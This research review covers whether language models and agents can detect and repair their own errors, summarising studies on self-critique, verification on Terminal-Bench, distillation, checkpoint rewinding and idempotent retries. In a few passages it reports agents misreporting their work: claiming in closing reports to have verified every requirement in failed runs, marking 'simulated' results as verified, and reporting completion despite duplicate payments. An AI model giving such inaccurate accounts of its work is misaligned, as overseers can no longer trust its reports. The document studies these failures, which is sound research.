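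*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models improve their best first answers on general tasks when prompted to criticize themselves. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training. The survey concluded that models could usually improve an answer once they had good feedback, and that producing the feedback was the bottleneck.

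The survey also separates the effect of correction from the effect of extra information. Some studies let a model search the web when it corrected an answer but not when it first wrote one. Any gain may then come from the search, so a fair comparison would allow search from the start. Running code is different because a model can't easily use a program's output before it has written the program.

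### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often seem to check their work along the way. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this checking corrects mistakes. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and used a language model to find every point where the reasoning reached a candidate answer.

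Over 90% of the passages that followed a candidate answer only confirmed it. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. This effect is small but positive, unlike the results from 2023.

This method misses corrections made before the first answer. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and fixes it before reaching any answer, Kang and colleagues count the result as a correct first try. A model that seems more likely to get a step right may therefore partly be recovering from errors within the step. In a separate experiment, they trained two small models on solutions with more reflection, which raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers.

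A more direct test is to plant errors in a model's reasoning and see whether it corrects them. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model tested corrected some planted errors, including models without special reasoning training. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 avoided a meaningful drop in performance.

Models also often fail to correct an error in their own output when they would correct the same error from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and reports a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across 14 open models, which fell by 89.3% when the word "Wait" was added after the error. These models could often correct the error but didn't start to do so without a prompt. A scaffold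 could supply that prompt, but it would also have to avoid prompting needless changes to correct work.

Newer models can gain a lot from rereading their answers when the question contains everything needed to check them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by going through the list. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

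On expert-level multiple-choice questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%. It changed 11% of all its answers from wrong to right but 8.5% from right to wrong, losing about three quarters of the answers it had originally got right. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, gained about one percentage point on the same questions and also changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

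A second pass may also help a reasoning model just by giving it more time to reason. Zhang limited Phi-4-reasoning-plus to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per pass on GSM8K, and about half of its first attempts reached the limit. Even so, revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong.

### Review by another model

A second model can review an answer without being biased by having written it, and a stronger one may catch errors that the first would miss. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when GPT-4 explained the faults, and that this also worked better than generating new programs. Part of that benefit comes from GPT-4 being the stronger model, so the result doesn't show how much a reviewer of equal ability would help.

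In one test, debate among copies of the same model improved on a single answer, but a majority vote worked better. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers on GSM8K. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

A reviewer can also fail because the material it receives is wrong. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of 95 failed runs. In 16 of these, the original fault was an invented fact or result, and in 6 it was a task description that was garbled as it passed between agents. A reviewer that receives the garbled description can approve a solution that fits it but doesn't solve the original task.

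### Evidence that agents don't use

An agent can receive evidence of a mistake and not act on it. Wang and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the error appeared before the error's final symptom in 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%). In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), no agent acted on the evidence; the agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

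Claude annotated the runs, using a separate instance for each. Wang and colleagues give no figure for agreement with human annotators. An annotator that reads a failed run from start to finish may also spot contradictions that were much harder to see while the agent was working.

To check part of Claude's work, the researchers took 88 runs and compared the step where Claude placed the original fault with the step that people had earlier labeled as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The only check that didn't involve Claude's annotations was an automatic text search of the raw records of 184 runs for a particular kind of crash. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter had blocked a call to the model, and in 25 of these the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Neither check tests the 72% or the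 88%, so both figures depend on Claude's annotations.

Because the sample contains only failed runs, the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore contradictory evidence in general. For the same reason, the sample can't be used to estimate how often agents recover once an error is detected. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. In Magentic-One, the lead agent that directs the others sometimes noticed that a run was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

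## How much agents gain between a first complete attempt and the final answer

To measure how often agents recover, researchers also need to know whether the agent's work was right before it began checking. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) graded both the first complete solution and the final answer in each run. Average accuracy across ten models rose from 31.9% to 57.3%, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Gains ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

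### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

Each model made three attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, always under the Terminus 2 scaffold. According to Harbor, the framework that distributes the benchmark, version 2.1 changed 26 of the tasks in version 2.0 to fix bugs, adjust time limits and resources, or make cheating harder. Luo and colleagues analyzed the resulting 2,669 trajectories in four steps:

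1. Three language models acted as judges. They read each trajectory without seeing its grade and located the candidate solution, the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution that it could have submitted.
2. The judges classified the agent's first round of checks on that candidate as exposing an error, exposing no error or giving no usable result. They ignored everything after the first repair.
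3. The researchers started a fresh copy of the task's environment, replayed the agent's recorded commands up to the candidate and ran the official tests on it. This worked for 98% of the runs they tried to replay.
4. They compared the candidate's grade with what the agent's own checks had shown, and with the grade at the end of the run.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete and compile a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. Its first full proof, the candidate, failed the official tests when replayed. When GLM-5.2 compiled this proof, it got an error on line 13. It found that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and rewrote that part. The final version compiled and passed the tests, so the run counts as a wrong candidate, a detected error and a successful repair.

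### What the first checks caught

| Measure | Probability | Average | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification attempted | P(agent checks, given a complete candidate) | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Errors detected | P(check shows an error, given a wrong candidate) | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals correct | P(candidate is wrong, given that the check shows an error) | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
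| Right candidates passed | P(check shows no error, given a right candidate) | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Passes truly correct | P(candidate is right, given that the check shows no error) | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors repaired | P(final solution is right, given a wrong candidate and a detected error) | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

The agents almost always checked their work, but just listing a folder to confirm that a file exists counted as a check. Luo and colleagues note that the basic Terminus 2 prompt doesn't tell the model to test its solution. However, the scaffold ends the run only after the agent declares the task complete in two consecutive turns (*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, 2026), which gives the agent another chance to check.

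An error was much more informative than a pass. Wrong candidates were at least six times as likely as right ones to show an error, but right candidates were only 2.3 times as likely as wrong ones to pass. Because about two thirds of all candidates were wrong, nearly half of those that passed were wrong.

When Claude Opus 4.8's checks passed a candidate, it was correct 67% of the time, compared with 30% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Opus did better because more of its candidates were right to begin with. Its checks were no more discriminating, since a right candidate was 2.1 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, compared with 3.1 times for Qwen3.5-9B.

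Agents also wrongly pass their own work under other scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes failed runs on Terminal-Bench 4 with the openJiuwen scaffold. In each of these runs, the agent stated in its closing report that it had verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its solution, such as a defect in its test code.

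False alarms did little damage by comparison. The checks flagged at most about 10% of correct candidates, and even if the agents had ruined all of these, accuracy would have fallen by only about 3 points. Checks that run code therefore easily meet the condition for being worthwhile, while models that only reread their answers often fail to meet it.

The judges counted an error as detected if a command's output contradicted the task's requirements, even if the agent didn't notice. The 61.4% detection rate may therefore include errors the agent overlooked, which would lower the repair rate. The repair rate also depends on the final grade, so if an agent fixed the error it found but left another in place, the repair counts as a failure.

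### Where the 25 points come from

The gain from detected and repaired errors is

(1 − initial accuracy) × detection rate × repair rate.

The averages give 68% × 61% × 49%, or about 21 points. But the models with the highest repair rates tend to start with fewer errors and detect a smaller share of them, so multiplying the averages overstates the result. Calculating the product for each model from the figures that Luo and colleagues report gives an average of 18.5 points:

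| Model | First candidate right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Points from detection and repair | Total gain in points | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 14.5 | 14.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 17.0 | 25.2 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 14.5 | 18.3 | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 17.1 | 23.1 | 74% |
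| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 23.7 | 24.9 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 16.1 | 20.0 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 19.0 | 29.4 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 20.9 | 28.3 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 19.7 | 36.5 | 54% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 22.5 | 33.9 | 66% |
| Average | 32% | 61% | 49% | 18.5 | 25.4 | 73% |

About 73% of the average gain comes from errors that the first checks caught and the agent then repaired. However, initial accuracy, unlike final accuracy, leaves out runs that never produced a complete candidate, which make up 15% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. If those runs count as wrong initially, the average gain becomes 26.5 points, and detection and repair account for 17.7 of them (67%). The share for individual models then ranges from 53% to 83%.

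The remaining 7 to 9 points come from wrong candidates that ended up right even though the first checks passed them or gave no usable result. This is a net figure, because agents also turned some right candidates into wrong ones. In some of the runs that ended up right, a later check may have found an error that the first checks missed, which would also be recovery.

In other cases, the agent may only have needed to finish the task. The Coq task required the compiled file as well as the proof, and that file did not exist when the replay stopped. Even a flawless proof would presumably have failed the tests at that point, and compiling it would have produced a right answer without any repair. Luo and colleagues don't report how common such cases are, so recovery could account for somewhat more or less of the gain than the table suggests.

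The table also suggests that Qwen3.5-9B is limited more by repair and GPT-5.5 more by detection. If Qwen3.5-9B had caught every error in its first checks but still repaired only 24% of them, detection and repair would have added 21 points instead of 14.5. If it had repaired every error it already caught, they would have added 61. For GPT-5.5, perfect detection would raise the contribution from 19 points to 38, and perfect repair only to 25. These figures overstate the gains from perfect detection, since errors that a model misses are probably harder to fix, and GPT-5.5 may already catch some of them later.

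### Why detected errors go unrepaired

An agent can fail to recover from an error because it misdiagnoses the problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, under three scaffolds. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed and decided every one. In 24% of the failed runs, once the agent had passed the point after which it never recovered, it spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after that point.

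Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs did they respond before recovery became impossible. Some of that difference comes from the counting method, because failed runs typically became unrecoverable just one step after the decisive error, which left agents much less time to respond. Still, the result fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that many agents fail even after a check has exposed the error.

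### The correlation between repair and final accuracy

Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy correlate at 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how important recovery is, but some of the correlation follows from the definitions, because every successful repair is also a final success. Detected and repaired errors account for about a third of all successes.

In the same data, initial accuracy, measured before any repair, correlates just as strongly with final accuracy (0.98). The detection rate correlates negatively with final accuracy (−0.92), probably because the errors that stronger models still make are harder to spot. Stronger models probably also write better first solutions and make better repairs. With only ten models, six from the Qwen family, the correlation can't separate skill at repair from general ability.

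### How reliable the starting point is

The measured gain depends on where the judges place the first candidate. Placing it too early overstates the gain because the official tests grade unfinished work, while placing it too late understates the gain because some repairs have already happened.

In 74% of the trajectories for which all three judges gave an answer, they agreed exactly on whether and where a candidate appeared. Luo and colleagues used the majority's answer, or the DeepSeek judge's when there was no majority. On 20 trajectories with human-corrected labels, the judges matched the labels 77% to 87% of the time on whether there was a candidate, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed. The researchers don't report a similar comparison for where the candidate appeared.

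Language models can be poor at locating a particular step in a long run. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, beat its rivals but was only 17.2% accurate on runs of 33 to 130 steps. Finding the first complete solution should be easier than finding the cause of a failure, but the judges could still make many mistakes on long runs.

In bug fixing, an agent's first and later attempts can be compared using tests instead of judges. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that produced a correct patch at any point, depending on the model and benchmark.

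Combining these shares with the final scores gives a gain for each of their four main settings:

| Model and benchmark | Correct after first edit (estimated) | Correct at the end | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 44% | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, SWE-bench Multilingual | 16% | 22% | 6 |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 25% | 48% | 23 |

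Most of these gains are smaller than those on Terminal-Bench, even though measuring from the first edit inflates them. A first edit may be only one part of a fix that spans several files, so some of the gain comes from finishing the patch. The models also differ from those Luo and colleagues tested, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of task.

The patch records also show that, in the four main settings, agents in successful runs took a median of 35% to 60% of their steps after the first correct patch, mostly for verification. Between 1% and 8% of runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one. The agents could not see the official tests, so they could not know for certain when to stop.

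*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses among 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent made an edit that closely resembled part of the reference fix, then overwrote or damaged it. In five, the earlier patch was identical to the reference, and all five passed when the researchers resubmitted them.

### One scaffold and ten models

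Luo and colleagues used Terminus 2 for all their diagnostic runs, so they can't say how the gain would change under a different scaffold. Final scores do change with the scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 78.2% under Terminus 2 and 83.4% under Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 74.6% under Terminus 2 and 78.9% under Claude Code. A scaffold could produce such a difference by improving the first candidate, the checks or the repairs, and the final score doesn't show which.

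Newer models also score higher than the ten in the study. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% in October, both under Terminus 2. If their first candidates are right more often, they have less to gain from repair, but nobody has published the same measurements for them.

### A gain after the first draft is not the loss without checks

The 25-point gain may overstate how much an agent would lose if it couldn't check its work. An agent that can compile a proof in a second has little reason to think through every line first, so it may write a rough version and use the compiler to find errors. That rough version could count as the first attempt, because the judges were told to count the first complete version even if the agent later called it preliminary. Without a compiler, the same model might take more care and write a better first version.

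The loss could also be larger, because the measurement leaves out errors the agent fixed while building its first complete solution. Zhao and colleagues counted errors throughout the run and found that the agent had recovered from at least one in 71% of successful runs. The average gain in Luo and colleagues' study implies that the first complete solution was wrong in at least 44% of successful runs. The two studies used different models and definitions, so the difference between 71% and 44% doesn't measure how much recovery happens before the first complete solution.

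A replay also doesn't show what the agent would have achieved by spending the same effort on a fresh solution. Olausson and colleagues found little difference between repairing short programs and starting again, but Luo and colleagues didn't make this comparison. Forbidding agents to run code is a more direct test of what they would lose without feedback.

### Training a model on checks of its own work

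Luo and colleagues also tried to improve checking and repair through training. The usual method, distillation, trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). But if the teacher does the whole task, the training examples show how to check the teacher's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's.

In their alternative, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), the student works until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and environment, plus an instruction to check the candidate, repair any defects and check again. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the official tests, remove the instruction from them, and train the student to predict the teacher's part of each run, using the student's own part only as context.

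They compared SCVD with training on complete teacher runs, using the same tasks and about 7,500 examples for each student. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs:

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Complete teacher runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
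| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by an average of 12.7 points. Training on complete teacher runs lowered performance on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks and scaffold differed from those in training, but SCVD largely avoided this drop.

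Better checking and repair explain only part of the 12.7-point improvement. A larger gain after the first candidate contributed 7.2 points, and better first candidates contributed 5.5, even though SCVD never trained the students to produce first candidates. SCVD beat training on complete teacher runs by an average of 7.1 points, about 4.1 of which came from better first candidates. Kang and colleagues had found a similar effect in maths, where training on solutions with more reflection mainly improved the first answer.

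Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may influence decisions earlier in the run. On tasks that all versions could solve, SCVD students took 12% to 36% fewer turns than the untrained models but generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement may come from more reasoning in each turn. The extra reasoning is less likely to explain SCVD's advantage over training on complete teacher runs, because students trained that way also wrote much more than before.

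A smaller experiment tested whether it matters which model writes the candidate. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B four times on the teacher's checks and repairs, changing only the model that produced the candidates. Accuracy was 33.3% with the student's own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with candidates from two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. The results with the larger Qwen models varied by four to five points between runs, so the small advantage of the student's own candidates over theirs may be due to chance. The four-point advantage over the teacher's candidates is better evidence that students learn more from corrections to their own mistakes, though it comes from only one student model.

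## Retrying, backtracking and undoing during a run

In the study by Luo and colleagues, agents repaired about half of the errors that their first checks caught. They worked in isolated environments, where they could overwrite a bad file and run the tests again. An agent that has charged a customer's card has fewer options. Broadly, an agent can respond to an error in four ways, and the scaffold has to store something different for each:

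| Response | Example | What the scaffold must store | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the same action | Sending a request again after a timeout | The exact request, ideally with a key that lets the service recognize a repeat | The first request may have worked |
| Try another route | Rewriting the line that handles prices | What the agent has tried and how it failed | Damage from the first route may remain |
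| Return to a saved state | Restoring files that a script overwrote | The files and the agent's context from the same moment | Nothing outside the saved state changes back |
| Compensate | Refunding a charge, sending a correction | The identity of the completed action and a way to offset it | The original action still happened |

The trajectory already contains most of what an agent needs for the first two. For the other two, the scaffold must have kept the right records before the error was discovered. It can't restore a file it never copied, and if a payment service's reply gets lost, the agent may not have the transaction number it needs for a refund.

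### How often agents recover without help

*When to Intervene?* introduces ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 trajectories from desktop and web tasks. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help.

In 553 of these recoveries, the agent visibly recognized its error. In one flight search, an agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later.

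In the other 172 recoveries (24%), the agent did not visibly recognize its error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages even though it knows that only one product fits the budget, then eventually pick that product without diagnosing the loop. A model of detection followed by repair does not cover these cases, in which the scaffold helps only by letting the agent continue.

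The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to fix it varied more.

The models differed both in how many errors they made and in how many they recovered from:

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
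|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrecovered per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it made about half as many errors and recovered from a larger share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the gap between the two Claude models' recovery rates was about the same (64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 43.8% for 3.7 Sonnet), while Kimi's rate fell to 52.7%. The web result isn't comparable because it comes from a different model and scaffold. The web records also lack screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm.

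Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Like Kapoor and colleagues' observations, these figures don't show how much recovery raised the success rate, because a hard task can cause both unrecovered errors and failure. The "some" group contains only runs with at least two errors, which may explain why it did no better than the "none" group. To measure the effect, researchers would have to copy a run at the moment of an error, correct the error in some copies and compare the results.

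A scaffold might save effort by stepping in only when an agent is unlikely to recover. A predictor trained on ReInBench identified 59% to 75% of the desktop errors that went unresolved, depending on the model, using the steps up to each error. The researchers did not test whether acting on its predictions would help.

### Errors that the environment doesn't reveal

*ReflectPO* found much less recovery in tool-calling tasks. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 84% of its runs, and it corrected every error in only 14% of those. On τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers under company rules, it corrected every error in 3% of the runs with errors. Its recovery rate of 19% per wrong step is far below ReInBench's 52%, but Qwen3-8B is a small model and the two measures differ. ReInBench counts repeated failed attempts before a recovery as part of one error, while ReflectPO counts every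 wrong step.

ReflectPO's training method, which rewards successful recovery, raised the share of recovered steps by only 2.5 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning. It raised the overall task score by 4.1 points more, and the model also made fewer errors.

The kind of error probably matters too. A click on the wrong field usually shows up in the next screenshot, but a tool may report success after changing the wrong record. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer-service, API and personal-app tasks. In one, the agent had turned on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models took over immediately after each error, with four levels of help, though the two GPT models ran on only 75 of the errors.

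| Help given | All models: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the wrong action | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 43% | 27% |

For a complete recovery, the agent also had to finish the task without damaging anything else and tell the user, if there was one, about the error.

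In the price bug, the failed test both signaled a mistake and supplied a missing fact. This comparison helps separate the two effects. Telling most models only that they had made a mistake made almost no difference, and neither did telling them where it was. Giving them a plan did help, possibly because they hadn't known how to undo the change, though a plan is also a clearer instruction to act. GPT-6.1-sol made better use of partial help. On the customer-service tasks, its correction rate rose from 24% to 29% when it was notified of the mistake, 37% when it was given the location and 42% when it was given a plan.

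Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of these errors were impossible to fix and found working fixes for 57. Whether the other 57 can be fixed is unknown. Among the fixable customer-service and API errors, the best model fully recovered in 54% of cases with a plan. Most models also inherited a history written by another model, which may be harder than continuing their own work. In *CUA-Recovery* (2026), where agents take over long desktop workflows from 2,250 error states, no agent recognized the error more than 44.0% of the time or succeeded more than 25.5% of the time within three attempts.

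Final scores can miss unrepaired damage. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the benchmark's tests left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained.

An agent may also finish a task after a poor repair. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly completed plans in which several tool calls could run at once. The plans contained errors such as a missing argument or a wrong dependency between steps. Every model completed more than 88% of the tasks, but their revised plans scored only 23 to 58 out of 100 for quality. Plans scored higher if they changed only what was necessary, fixed later steps that the error affected and finished efficiently. A repair that works but wastes effort can therefore score low.

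### Returning to a saved state

An agent can sometimes avoid repairing damage by going back to a point before it happened. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt. The system restores the context and files together and adds the note, and the agent continues from there.

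In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalog its image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay unchanged. When run in the wrong mode, the catalog script overwrote unreadable files with valid images.

- Without rewinding, the agent repaired the library, then ran the script in the wrong mode and lost the six broken files. It made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
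- When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it got the original files back but lost its library repairs. After 26 restarts, it met eight.
- With AgentRewind, it also ran the script in the wrong mode, but then returned to the moment before it did so. This restored the files and kept the repairs, and it met all ten.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. They also removed parts of it, using GPT-5.4 throughout:

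| What the agent could restore | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it continued from the current state | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files but not context, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Context but not files, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent's record no longer matched its workspace. Rewinding without a note also did harm, since the agent could repeat the same mistake.

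MettleBench favors rewinding in some ways, because its tasks include many operations that destroy data and the agent learns after each failed submission which requirement it failed first. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 78.7% when the agent simply continued, 70.8% with full restarts and 83.1% with AgentRewind. The difference between AgentRewind and continuing is four tasks. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens, so these results don't compare the strategies at equal compute.

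In another test, on 50 failed runs, the agent continued from each run's final state both with and without AgentRewind. It completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without. This is stronger evidence for rewinding than the correlation in ReInBench, because both continuations started from the same failure.

Desktop agents often have no such checkpoints and must restore an earlier state themselves, by closing windows or reversing edits. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely do this on their own. Explicitly instructing them to return to a given state raised their success rate at restoring it by an average of 17.9 points.

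Bang and colleagues also restarted an agent from chosen points in runs it had failed. For the same small number of retries, restarting just before the error worked better than restarting the whole task, though the gap shrank with more retries. The benefit was much smaller when agents had to restore the earlier state themselves. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at restoring states. Each figure averages only two runs, and the changes are similar in size to the variation between runs.

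### Payments, messages and lost replies

AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent pays an invoice at step 40 and then rewinds to step 30, its files and context return to their step 30 state, but the supplier still has the money. The agent's context no longer contains the payment, so the agent may pay again unless its note mentions the first payment.

A refund can compensate for a duplicate payment, and a second email can correct the first, but neither erases what happened. The studies of lost replies below mostly measure whether agents avoid duplicate actions, so they offer little evidence of how well agents compensate for duplicates once they occur.

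Retrying is risky when an agent doesn't know whether an action has taken effect. If a payment request times out, the request may never have arrived, or the service may have made the payment but its reply was lost. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated this and three related problems: updates that take time to appear, actions that complete only in part, and conflicts with another process. Before allowing a retry, their scaffold checked whether the action had already happened. It also attached an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service ignore a repeated request.

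One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, checking and keys raised success from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. A separate experiment on the same task compared three policies:

| After an unclear failure | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
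| Check, but never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if the action seems not to have happened | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking therefore accounted for the improvement, and retries added no clear benefit. But Mansoor and colleagues tested one small model on two simulated tasks, and they told the baseline agent to retry without checking. Their results show that retrying without checking is dangerous, but not how often agents would do it without being told to.

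*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs, leaving them to decide whether to retry. When a service had completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They usually looked up the result before trying again. When the scaffold automatically retried failed requests, as is standard, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

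However, checking cannot always prevent duplicate actions. If a request is delayed, the agent sees a timeout and then finds no sign of the action, just as it would if the request had been lost. A policy that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it, and if the original then arrives, the action happens twice. Li proved that no policy based only on checking can avoid this unless the delay has a known limit. The strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs with delayed requests, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered a successful request twice and no error message appeared.

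Idempotency keys prevent most duplicate actions, because the service carries out requests with the same key only once. When every service accepted them, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Three commercial scaffolds and a minimal loop gave nearly the same results with the same model, so the design of the services mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

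### Whether recovery is a separate ability

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. Its recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault that succeeded, counting only pairs in which the normal run succeeded. In the main experiment, two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but their recovery rate was 46.7% when a service completed an action and its reply was lost. The gap was larger for newer models. With a rule that repeated any failed call up to three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 81.0% of normal runs but had a recovery rate of only 21.1%.

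Success without faults therefore poorly predicts success with them, but the gap depends on the type of fault, the retry rule and the services as well as the model. With the same retry rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together recovered in 78.4% of cases when the fault came before the action took effect, and in 21.5% when it came afterwards. In four tasks where the fault interrupted a change halfway, retrying never worked, while checking first worked 25.9% of the time. When every service accepted idempotency keys, recovery from lost replies reached 97.2%. Sah and colleagues measured the combined effect of the model, the retry rule and the services, which explains why their duplicate rates are much higher than the 0.5% that Li found when strong models decided for themselves whether to retry. Sah and colleagues used only 12 test tasks, so their exact rates are uncertain.

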